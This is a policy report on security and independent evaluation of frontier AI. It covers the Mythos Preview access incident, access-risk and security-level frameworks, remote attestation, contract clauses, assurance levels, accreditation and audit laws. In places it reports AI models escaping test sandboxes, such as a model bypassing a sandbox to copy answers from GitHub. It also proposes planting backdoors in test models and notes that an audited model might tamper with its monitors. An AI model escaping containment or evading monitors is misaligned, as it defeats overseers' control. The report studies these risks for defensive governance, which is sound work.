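Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave it to a small group of companies so they could find and fix flaws in software. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users also had access.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments, but did not confirm that the access had taken place. The company said it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

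The other details come from the press. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that members of a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg's source backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story came out. The members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they had asked it for simple things such as websites.

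Tom's Hardware also traces part of the problem to an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that supplies human feedback to AI developers. Attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and information from that breach later helped the group find Mythos. If this is right, Anthropic's restriction depended partly on the security of a tool used by one of its suppliers.

Anthropic had chosen its early customers carefully, but the reported failure was in a vendor's access control. The unauthorized use was harmless, so a classifier that looks for hacking would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic or the vendor would have had to notice that the wrong people were using the account.

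None of these reports claims that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could presumably end the group's access. VKTR reported at the time that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had done so or whether it knew how the group got in. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

It is hard to say what changed because of the vendor case. Anthropic later described a company-wide security effort that began in early April, before Bloomberg's story, but its description doesn't mention the case. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

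Suppliers may still have been a weak point in the autumn. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, writes that AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Access to business systems is different from access to model weights.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to work out what risks each kind of access creates. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts, many of whom took part in three workshops in late 2025. Google funded the work, and participants included staff from frontier developers as well as evaluators. The paper covers only closed models.

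The matrix has eight rows for types of access, from sending prompts to controlling the machines that run the model, and eight columns for security risks. A rating of HIGH means the access is a primary way to carry out an attack that would otherwise be much harder. MED means it helps substantially, and LOW means it helps only a little or indirectly.

The "query and inference" row fits an evaluator who sends prompts to an unreleased model and reads the answers. The table pairs its ratings with controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend elsewhere in their report.

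| Risk | Rating | How it could happen | Some recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MED | Systematic queries produce answers for training a copy | Session logs, limits on API access, rules on destroying data |
| Capability reconstruction | LOW | Probing maps what the model can do | Endpoint limited to the task, review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Prompts do not alter the weights | — |
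| Jailbreak | HIGH | The evaluator finds prompts that defeat the safeguards | Time limits, agreed procedure for disclosure |
| Weaponisation | MED | Someone uses a jailbreak or dangerous answer to do harm | Vetting, prompt reporting of dangerous capabilities |
| Accidental exposure | LOW | The evaluator reveals an unfixed weakness | Secure handling, training, incident reports |
| Credential compromise | MED | A login leaks or staff share it carelessly | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, security assessment |
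| Access persistence | MED | The account works after the job ends | Automatic expiry, checks when staff leave |

The only HIGH rating in the row is for jailbreaks. Evaluators are often hired to find these, so preventing them from looking would defeat the purpose. The useful controls concern who hears about a successful jailbreak and how quickly the developer can fix it.

The last two risks are the most relevant to the Mythos case, and Hurel and colleagues stress that they amplify threats across many kinds of access. The fixes are ordinary, such as setting an evaluator's login to expire on the last day of the contract.

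Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The matrix rates how much a type of access contributes to an attack but doesn't account for how dangerous the model is, so a developer would need to add that before using it. Query access to Mythos Preview gets the same MED rating for weaponisation as query access to a much weaker model, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people might do by querying it.

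### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on the theft of model weights sets out five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to resist, and includes all the measures from the levels below it. Dan Lahav, now Irregular's chief executive, co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | What it adds for suppliers |
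|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication | Check the reputation of outside software |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security tests | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security | Supply chain security that matches the organisation's own |
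| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers | A stated supply-chain standard for all software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network outside production use, eight layers | Only internal or extremely reliable providers |

The output limits at SL4 rely on the size of frontier models' weights, which take up terabytes. A thief could copy 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware limited output to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 23 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to normal work.

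The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on its two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2, but much less on the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable. Others have since written a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* based on RAND's levels.

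The levels address theft, so they offer little protection against what reportedly happened with Mythos Preview. A developer could secure its weights to SL5, and a contractor's friends could still use the model through a working account.

### Whether the rules reach clouds and evaluators

Developers' safety frameworks are policies that set stronger protection for more dangerous models. In 2024 RAND found that these frameworks often named the attackers a model should withstand but lacked concrete plans for stopping them. RAND offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

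A promise to protect model weights has to cover them wherever they are. If a developer meets SL3 in its own data centres but gives a copy to a cloud provider that only meets SL2, the model has SL2 protection. RAND accounts for this by including models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, and by requiring at SL3 that the supply chain be as secure as the organisation itself.

Anthropic cannot easily check a cloud provider's security because it cannot log in to the AWS accounts that run its models. Bedrock's FedRAMP High authorisation is some evidence of security, but compliance with that standard is only one of dozens of measures RAND lists for SL4. It doesn't establish that the cloud has the others, such as hardware limits on output.

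For evaluators, Anthropic's published practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cybersecurity tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents. They focus mostly on containing the model and do little to protect against intruders, apart from an instruction to store API keys outside the test environment. They set no rules for vetting staff, storing transcripts or closing old accounts, and they don't cover an evaluator who tests only biology. Private contracts may fill these gaps. When Anthropic published the practices in August, it was also preparing another set for partners with access to Mythos 5.

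### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A developer can check some of what a cloud provider does without trusting its staff. Companies encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them in memory to run the model. An administrator with enough control over the machine could then copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights in an area of memory that the chip encrypts and the host's administrators and operating system cannot read.

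Remote attestation lets the developer confirm that it is dealing with such an area before it hands over the key to the weights. The details vary between chips, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate that vouches for it.
2. The host starts the protected area. As each piece of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes.
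3. The system combines the hashes into a running measurement, M(new) = H(M(old), H(software)), where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded.
4. The developer sends a random number. The chip puts this number, the measurement and its security settings into a report and signs it. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report.
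5. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the one it calculated from the software it had approved.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.

If a host removes the classifier from the approved software to save money, the measurement changes, the developer's key server does not release the key, and the host has only an encrypted file. The same check would show whether a host had installed the latest classifier, which Anthropic cannot otherwise see directly on Bedrock. But this works only if the classifier is part of the measured software. If it runs on another server, that server needs its own attestation.

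The developer learns which software started but not whether it is secure, since an inference engine with a flaw that leaks weights still produces the correct measurement. Software that loads later may not be measured, and a physical attack on the chip or a flaw in its design can undermine the process. The developer also has to trust the manufacturer, and cannot tell whether someone has another, unprotected copy of the weights.

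Attestation also provides no information about people. It could confirm that a monitoring program was running, but not that anybody would act on its alerts. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert on 27 June. Attestation would not have exposed the Mythos users either, because the correct software can still serve someone who isn't authorized to use it.

Many of RAND's experts saw confidential computing as the next big step in protecting weights. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

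### When security narrows an audit

Evaluators often learn the most from the kinds of access that most concern security teams. Hurel and colleagues rate write access to a model's internals as the riskiest kind, because someone could use it to remove the model's safety training or insert a backdoor. Evaluators need similar access to fine-tune a model and find out what it can do without that training.

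Limits on how many people can access the weights cause a similar problem. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the low tens of people. Six METR employees would take up a large part of that allowance, and a developer under pressure to cut the list would probably remove outsiders first.

Much of this conflict disappears if evaluators can use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND recommends restricted interfaces for this reason, and Hurel and colleagues suggest secure environments that block exports. But a tight limit on output can still ruin an experiment. If a model produces 2 megabytes of activations for each token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would produce 2 gigabytes. Exporting 10,000 such transcripts at 1 megabyte a second would take a researcher about 231 days, ten times the 23-day delay that the same limit would impose on a thief.

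The evaluator could run the analysis inside the developer's secure environment and take out only the results, which might fit in a few kilobytes. But the developer then controls the machines, can watch the evaluator's methods, and may insist on inspecting everything that leaves. Unless the contract limits what the developer may block, it can use a check for stolen weights to screen the evaluator's conclusions. An independent person could check exports for secrets with no stake in whether the findings are embarrassing.

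Developers can also cite security when they just want to avoid scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that security concerns may be stifling outside evaluation, but they don't define how much access is sufficient, so their matrix is better for justifying restrictions than for identifying excessive ones. A developer that refuses access should have to name the risk and explain why a narrower control, such as an expiring login or an environment that blocks exports, wouldn't address it.

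Strict security requirements could also leave fewer evaluators to choose from. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory security assessment before an evaluator gets access, which Accenture could pass more easily than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. Small evaluators can avoid much of the cost of meeting such requirements by working on the developer's premises and devices, but this makes them more dependent on the company they are examining. There is less reason to relax the requirements for cloud providers, because they hold the weights themselves and can afford to protect them.

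## Contracts, professional standards and accreditation

Developers, evaluators and hosts could adopt common rules without waiting for new laws. The main tools are contract terms, voluntary standards, published levels of assurance for audits, and accreditation, in which an authority formally recognises a testing or auditing body as competent and impartial.

| Tool | Who sets the rule | Who checks it | What follows a breach | Main weakness |
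|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Developer and contractor | Developer, if it has audit rights | Suspension, damages, lost business | Terms are private, and many hosts of open-weight models have no contract |
| Voluntary standard | A group of evaluators or developers | Usually nobody | Criticism | Firms can ignore it |
| Assurance level | Auditor, from a published scale | Nobody yet | Damage to the auditor's reputation, if anyone notices | Auditors can overstate the level |
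| Accreditation | Standards committees | Accreditation body | Suspension or withdrawal | Slow, with few agreed methods for AI |

### Contract terms

Contracts are the quickest to change, because developers already sign one with each evaluator and authorised cloud. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, partly so that a developer can't shop around for the most agreeable auditor. But standard terms can spread bad practice. A contract Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Reuters also reports discussion of a rule that would stop embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

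Common terms also have to apply to subcontractors. A consulting firm might win an audit, hire a small laboratory for the biology and rent machines from a cloud company. Brundage and colleagues suggest "flow-down" agreements, which pass the main contract's duties to each subcontractor, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole job.

#### A clause on isolation

A clause that covered the 2026 failure at Irregular might look like this in outline. The time limits are only suggestions.

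1. **Set-up record.** Before each test, both companies sign a record of every outside address the test machines can reach, what the prompt tells the model about internet access, and who is responsible at each company.
2. **Acceptance test.** Within 24 hours before the run, and after any change, the evaluator tries to reach the internet from every machine the model can use. The developer repeats the check with its own script. The evaluator also checks that no fictional name matches a real domain.
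3. **Automatic stop.** Any connection outside the agreed list ends the run and alerts a person at both companies.
4. **Notice.** The evaluator informs the developer within 24 hours, along with every other client that used the same environment. It informs affected outsiders as soon as it can identify them.
5. **Audit rights.** The developer, or an independent inspector, can examine the machines and logs without warning.
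6. **Suspension.** All tests in that environment stop until someone outside the team that built it confirms the repair.
7. **Subcontractors.** The same terms bind anyone who supplies machines or staff for the test.

The acceptance test alone would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, and the set-up record would have shown the contradiction between Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's machines. Irregular has drawn a similar lesson and plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and assumptions. It also wants companies to settle in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident.

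The duty to warn other clients addresses a wider problem described in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025): researchers who find a flaw that affects many developers often tell only one. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that software penetration testers have set rules on whom to tell and when, while his own disclosures of AI flaws were ad hoc. His example, reported by the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, was a flaw in a model's API, which affects both the developer and every company that builds on the API. A notice clause agreed beforehand would let an evaluator warn all its clients without first negotiating over confidentiality.

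The clause would not have prevented the other escapes. OpenAI ran the environment behind the Hugging Face breach itself, so no contractor had obligations to it there, and UK AISI had chosen to allow internet access. Penalties are also limited, because the organisations that the models attacked were not parties to the contract and a firm with a few dozen employees could not pay for a disaster. Raising the damages might not help, because small evaluators could then refuse to test the most dangerous models, which Brundage and colleagues already consider a risk. A developer can threaten to switch evaluators, but it has few alternatives, and suspending an evaluator days before a launch also hurts the developer.

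#### A clause on endpoints

For hosts, the developer could make the right to sell a model depend on passing an endpoint test:

- The developer keeps a reference copy with the approved settings and safeguards.
- Before launch, the host must match it on accuracy, the spread of answers, refusals and classifier blocks.
- An independent tester repeats the comparison every week, and after any change to the weights, inference engine, chat template or classifiers. It uses ordinary customer accounts and prompts the host has not seen.
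- After a failure, the tester tries again with new prompts. A second failure goes to the developer and to customers, and the host has five working days to repair the endpoint before the developer suspends it.
- If a required classifier is missing, suspension is immediate.

The retest protects honest hosts. If the tester used the usual 5% false alarm rate without a retest, a host that matched the reference perfectly would have about a 93% chance of failing at least once in 52 weekly tests (1 − 0.95⁵²). Requiring two failures in a row cuts the weekly false alarm rate to 0.25% and the yearly one to about 12%. The retest also makes real faults harder to confirm. If each test has an 80% chance of catching a fault, there is a 64% chance that both catch it in a given week, and about a 95% chance that both catch it in at least one of three weeks.

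Hosts should not be the only ones to run the test. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator let Boeing self-certify 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% felt undue pressure from management.

The clause would not bind independent hosts of open-weight models unless they had signed an agreement with the developer. Their customers could partly make up for this by putting the same test in their own contracts. A bank or government department that buys a lot of capacity might get a host to agree, but a small software company probably could not.

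### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum launched in December 2025 with AEF-1 as its first standard. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of organisations working in the public interest. The forum's eight founding members include Transluce, METR, SecureBio and RAND, but not Irregular, Apollo Research or Gray Swan.

AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, mainly protects the evaluator's independence. Evaluators choose their own methods, payment does not depend on the result, and reports disclose conflicts of interest, limits on access and constraints on publication. The description does not cover network isolation, so an evaluator could probably have followed AEF-1 and still left a test machine online.

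The forum does not appear to inspect anyone's work or punish breaches. SecureBio had only four working days with Astra, far below the 20 that AEF-1 suggests. The visible consequence was that readers learned of the shortfall, which is better than leaving it unreported, but OpenAI still released the model.

In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for stronger standards. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. The agreements announced that autumn fall short of this. Anthropic gives METR much more access than it gives SecureBio, and OpenAI limits each assessor to a particular scope. Equal access would help evaluators check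 one another, but it would also expose a developer's secrets to more people.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' group Frontier Model Forum, describes how member companies use outsiders to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate", so a developer that skips one can still claim to have followed the guidance.

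A separate letter in October had 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It asked organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default, and proposed an international body to set containment standards and publish failures, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The signatories thought companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he saw the incidents mainly as engineering errors. Even if he is right, such errors are a reason to want containment standards, since ordinary engineering checks can prevent them.

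Irregular's promised white paper could supply some of the missing detail on containment. The company wants it to cover when tests should have internet access and how to set them up safely, but it is unclear whether Irregular has published it. Irregular knows better than most how such a test can go wrong, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping realistic online tests acceptable. Other evaluators and security experts would need to review its advice before anyone treated it as a standard.

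Adopting a common tool is not enough either. InfoCom reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed the restrictions of a sandbox based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Voluntary schemes can work if customers pay attention to the results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations modelled on Euro NCAP run AI tests. Euro NCAP has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997, and carmakers take part voluntarily because a strong rating is valuable to them. Car buyers can easily compare star ratings, but few customers could judge which of two evaluators followed AEF-1 better.

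### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would make some of these differences easier to see. An AAL indicates how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion. A high level does not mean the developer is safe, because a very thorough audit might find that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Usual length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
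|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several model versions, with classifiers on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Poor practices hidden behind good documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Faults in systems it did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
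| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

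The costs are rough estimates. Higher levels also require auditors to be more independent, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay them.

If a developer claimed that its outside cybersecurity tests had no internet access, an AAL-1 auditor would probably read the policy, ask the responsible manager and accept the answer. In spring 2026 Anthropic would have given an honest but incorrect answer. An AAL-2 auditor would examine the network settings and logs of a sample of tests, which might not include a faulty one. An AAL-3 auditor would monitor the connections continuously, and an AAL-4 auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

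AAL-2 auditors also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They could do this with the equality tests developed for comparing hosts.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

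The agreements of autumn 2026 meet some of AAL-2's requirements. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest, since METR's staff can use internal tools and talk fairly freely to employees. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough, and it can see training records, but OpenAI limits whom it may interview, and Apollo has complained about the narrow scope. Neither evaluator appears to have published a conclusion that clearly meets AAL-2, which also calls for an accredited auditor. AAL-3 in early 2027 therefore looks unlikely.

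An auditor can currently choose its own label, and nobody checks it. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the conclusion holds. It would need government backing to have real authority over auditors, but foundations or insurers could pay for a weaker version that only published its findings.

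### What accreditation would require

Three international standards cover parts of an AI evaluator's work:

- **ISO/IEC 17025** is for testing laboratories. A laboratory must be impartial, employ competent staff, use methods that are valid for their purpose and estimate the uncertainty in its results. It must also keep records that would let someone repeat the test.
- **ISO/IEC 17020** is for inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition distinguishes fully independent inspectors (Type A) from those that belong to an organisation involved with what they inspect (Types B and C). Even a Type A body can take fees from the company it inspects.
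- **ISO/IEC 42006** is for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. Certification does not establish that any particular model is safe.

Irregular's hacking tests would fit ISO/IEC 17025 best, and METR's reviews of monitoring systems are closer to 17020. A consulting firm that examined only a developer's procedures might seek accreditation under 42006. An audit of a whole developer would draw on all three.

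A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to examine the applicant's staff, records and work, and can later suspend or withdraw accreditation. But visits are usually a year or more apart, so an assessor could easily miss a wrong setting that appeared in January and was gone by August. Accreditation would be more useful for checking that an evaluator had a reliable routine for finding such faults.

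Accreditors also need something definite to assess. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a draft standard for testing AI, but does not expect it to prescribe particular methods because the field changes too fast. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for an appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models. Laboratories can get accreditation for methods they developed themselves if they can show that the methods work. This is difficult for a test of whether a model is secretly deceptive, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

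### A test for the evaluators

Laboratories deal with part of this problem through proficiency testing. An organiser might prepare a batch of water with a known amount of lead, send identical bottles to 50 laboratories and compare their answers with the true value. The usual score is:

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score above 3 or below −3 means the laboratory should look for a fault. Suppose an organiser had set X at 96% and σ at 2 points when three government institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same maths problems. Singapore's original result of 89.9% would have scored about −3.1, while the British and American results would have been well within the satisfactory range.

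The institutes' later joint exercises resemble proficiency testing, but the organisers didn't know the correct results beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that uses blind data, but the programme tests models rather than evaluators. To test evaluators, the organiser would need to plant faults in advance.

#### Finding planted faults

The organiser could make 20 versions of an open-weight model of modest ability and train ten of them to misbehave in a specific way, such as adding a security flaw to code whenever the prompt mentions a certain company. The other ten would get the same amount of harmless training, so that evaluators could not pass simply by noticing that a model had been altered. Every evaluator would have the same access and number of days to decide which versions were faulty, and would have to provide evidence.

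An evaluator that guessed at random would have about a 0.6% chance of reaching a pass mark of 16 out of 20, while one that judged each version correctly 90% of the time would have about a 96% chance. With only ten versions and a pass mark of eight, the random guesser's chance would rise to 5.5%, which is too high when dozens of firms take the test.

A separate exercise would test containment. The organiser would supply a test scenario with one outside connection left open, leading only to a server the organiser owns. It would also supply a simple program that stands in for the model and tries a fixed list of escape routes. The best evaluators would find the open connection before starting the program. Others might catch the escape as it happened, and the organiser would record how long they took to stop the run and notify the client. An evaluator that would have made Irregular's mistake could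 find this out without harming a real company.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because deliberately trained behaviour could leave clearer traces. Failing the test would therefore be more informative than passing it, since a pass would show that an evaluator can find some faults but not that it would catch a model that had learned to deceive on its own. Evaluators would also take extra care if they knew they were being tested, so a developer could help by disguising some samples as ordinary jobs.

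The organiser should not be a developer that hires the evaluators, since it could make the test easier for those it favours. The international network of government institutes would be a reasonable choice, though its members are evaluators too and would need someone else to test them.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

An evaluator can follow every rule, pass every proficiency test and still soften its conclusions to keep a client. Financial auditing is a good test of whether uniform rules prevent this, because its rules are detailed and long established.

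Professional standards did not prevent a conflict of interest at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a lot to lose by upsetting its client and sometimes reviewed work it had helped to design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act then restricted consulting by auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies still paid their auditors, however, and PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and giving too little attention to detail. The scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, exposed similar pressure on auditors to keep a large client.

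These cases show that uniform rules are insufficient, but the rules may still have helped, since nobody can count the frauds that ordinary audits discouraged. They worked best with an outside inspector and limits on the auditor's other business, and most AI evaluators are subject to neither. Accenture has arranged to promote Anthropic's tools while its AI business prepares to evaluate the company's models, and a similar overlap made Andersen's position awkward.

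Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began with an association that more than 20 business owners set up to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865 (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Because the association insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to find the dangerous ones.

Modern TÜV companies often work for a manufacturer that chooses and pays them. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such inspectors had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Every inspector in Europe worked under the same rules, but the rules required too little. It is hard to know whether TÜV Rheinland would have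 inspected PIP more closely if someone else had paid it.

Who pays an AI evaluator matters most when the evaluator has to decide how much to test and how bluntly to report bad news. Changing who pays would not solve every problem. Anthropic had no reason to want an open internet connection at Irregular, and an independently funded evaluator could have made the same mistake.

Auditors in other fields limit the share of their fees that comes from any one client to 10% or 15%. An evaluator with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, but there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit.

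#### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. At the lowest estimate, $10 million would cover about ten AAL-2 audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, move evaluators between companies after a set period and provide a protected way to report interference. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment.

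The fund could still depend on developers, since they could threaten to stop contributing if they disliked its choices. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which developers run, should convene the founding members and provide the first money. A single fund would also have great power over evaluators, because one that fell out with it might lose all its paid work, whereas an evaluator that loses a client today can look for another. Developers would also still control access to their models unless contributing to the fund obliged them to admit any evaluator it chose.

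A regulator could instead assign an evaluator to each developer and charge the developer a fee. This would protect evaluators better, since a developer could not dismiss them for bad news. The objections are that governments struggle to match industry salaries, may not know which evaluator suits a particular model, and could choose one for political reasons. A legal duty also encourages companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for evaluators to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

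Insurers could also pay, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an AI catastrophe could affect many clients at once, which makes it hard to insure. Donations, which support METR, avoid most of these conflicts, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable to support a whole industry. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which alternative works best and declined to recommend one, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The agreements announced by early December still let developers choose their evaluators.

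#### Keeping the field open to new evaluators

Each of these improvements adds costs that large firms can bear more easily. Suppose accreditation, security checks and proficiency tests cost an evaluator $500,000 a year. A firm that does 50 audits a year would spend $10,000 per audit, while a firm that does five would spend $100,000, which is a third of the cost of a cheap AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues note that a few large organisations dominate product testing, partly because they can spread the cost of many accreditations. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, expects rising security requirements to make access harder for outside evaluators generally.

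A fund that accepted only evaluators with a track record, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, would add to the problem, because new firms need work to build a track record. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical jobs under a lead auditor, and would train academic researchers to join audits. A pooled fund could also pay the fees for a new evaluator's first proficiency tests. A small team that judged 19 of the 20 test versions correctly could then show clients that result, which is better evidence of its ability than a well-known name.

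## What laws and governments require

By December 2026, several governments had laws that mention outside evaluators or auditors of frontier AI, but most of the duties fall on developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California is writing rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one, and New York only asks developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved. In the European Union, outside evaluation depends mainly on a voluntary code of practice.

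### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

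The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which came before the final text, requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

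The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so regulators might never see what the developer removed.

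The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that the audit checks only whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not how dangerous a model is or whether its safeguards are good enough. Some frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor cannot meaningfully check. Because developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks, the law also gives them a reason to keep the frameworks vague.

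The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York require similar frameworks but provide no clear way to verify that developers follow them. Even a narrow audit could expose a company that had promised to check its contractors' test environments but had not done so.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level would cost $1 million or more, so a developer's first fine might be no larger than what it saved by skipping a thorough audit. The engrossed bill does not assign any agency to license or inspect the auditors.

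### California's registry and its designated auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors. The first, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

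A registered auditor cannot take a job if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though ordinary fees are allowed. It also cannot audit its own work. Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI to debug its training, would therefore have trouble auditing the parts it had worked on. Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools might count as a forbidden business relationship, but the agency would have to decide that.

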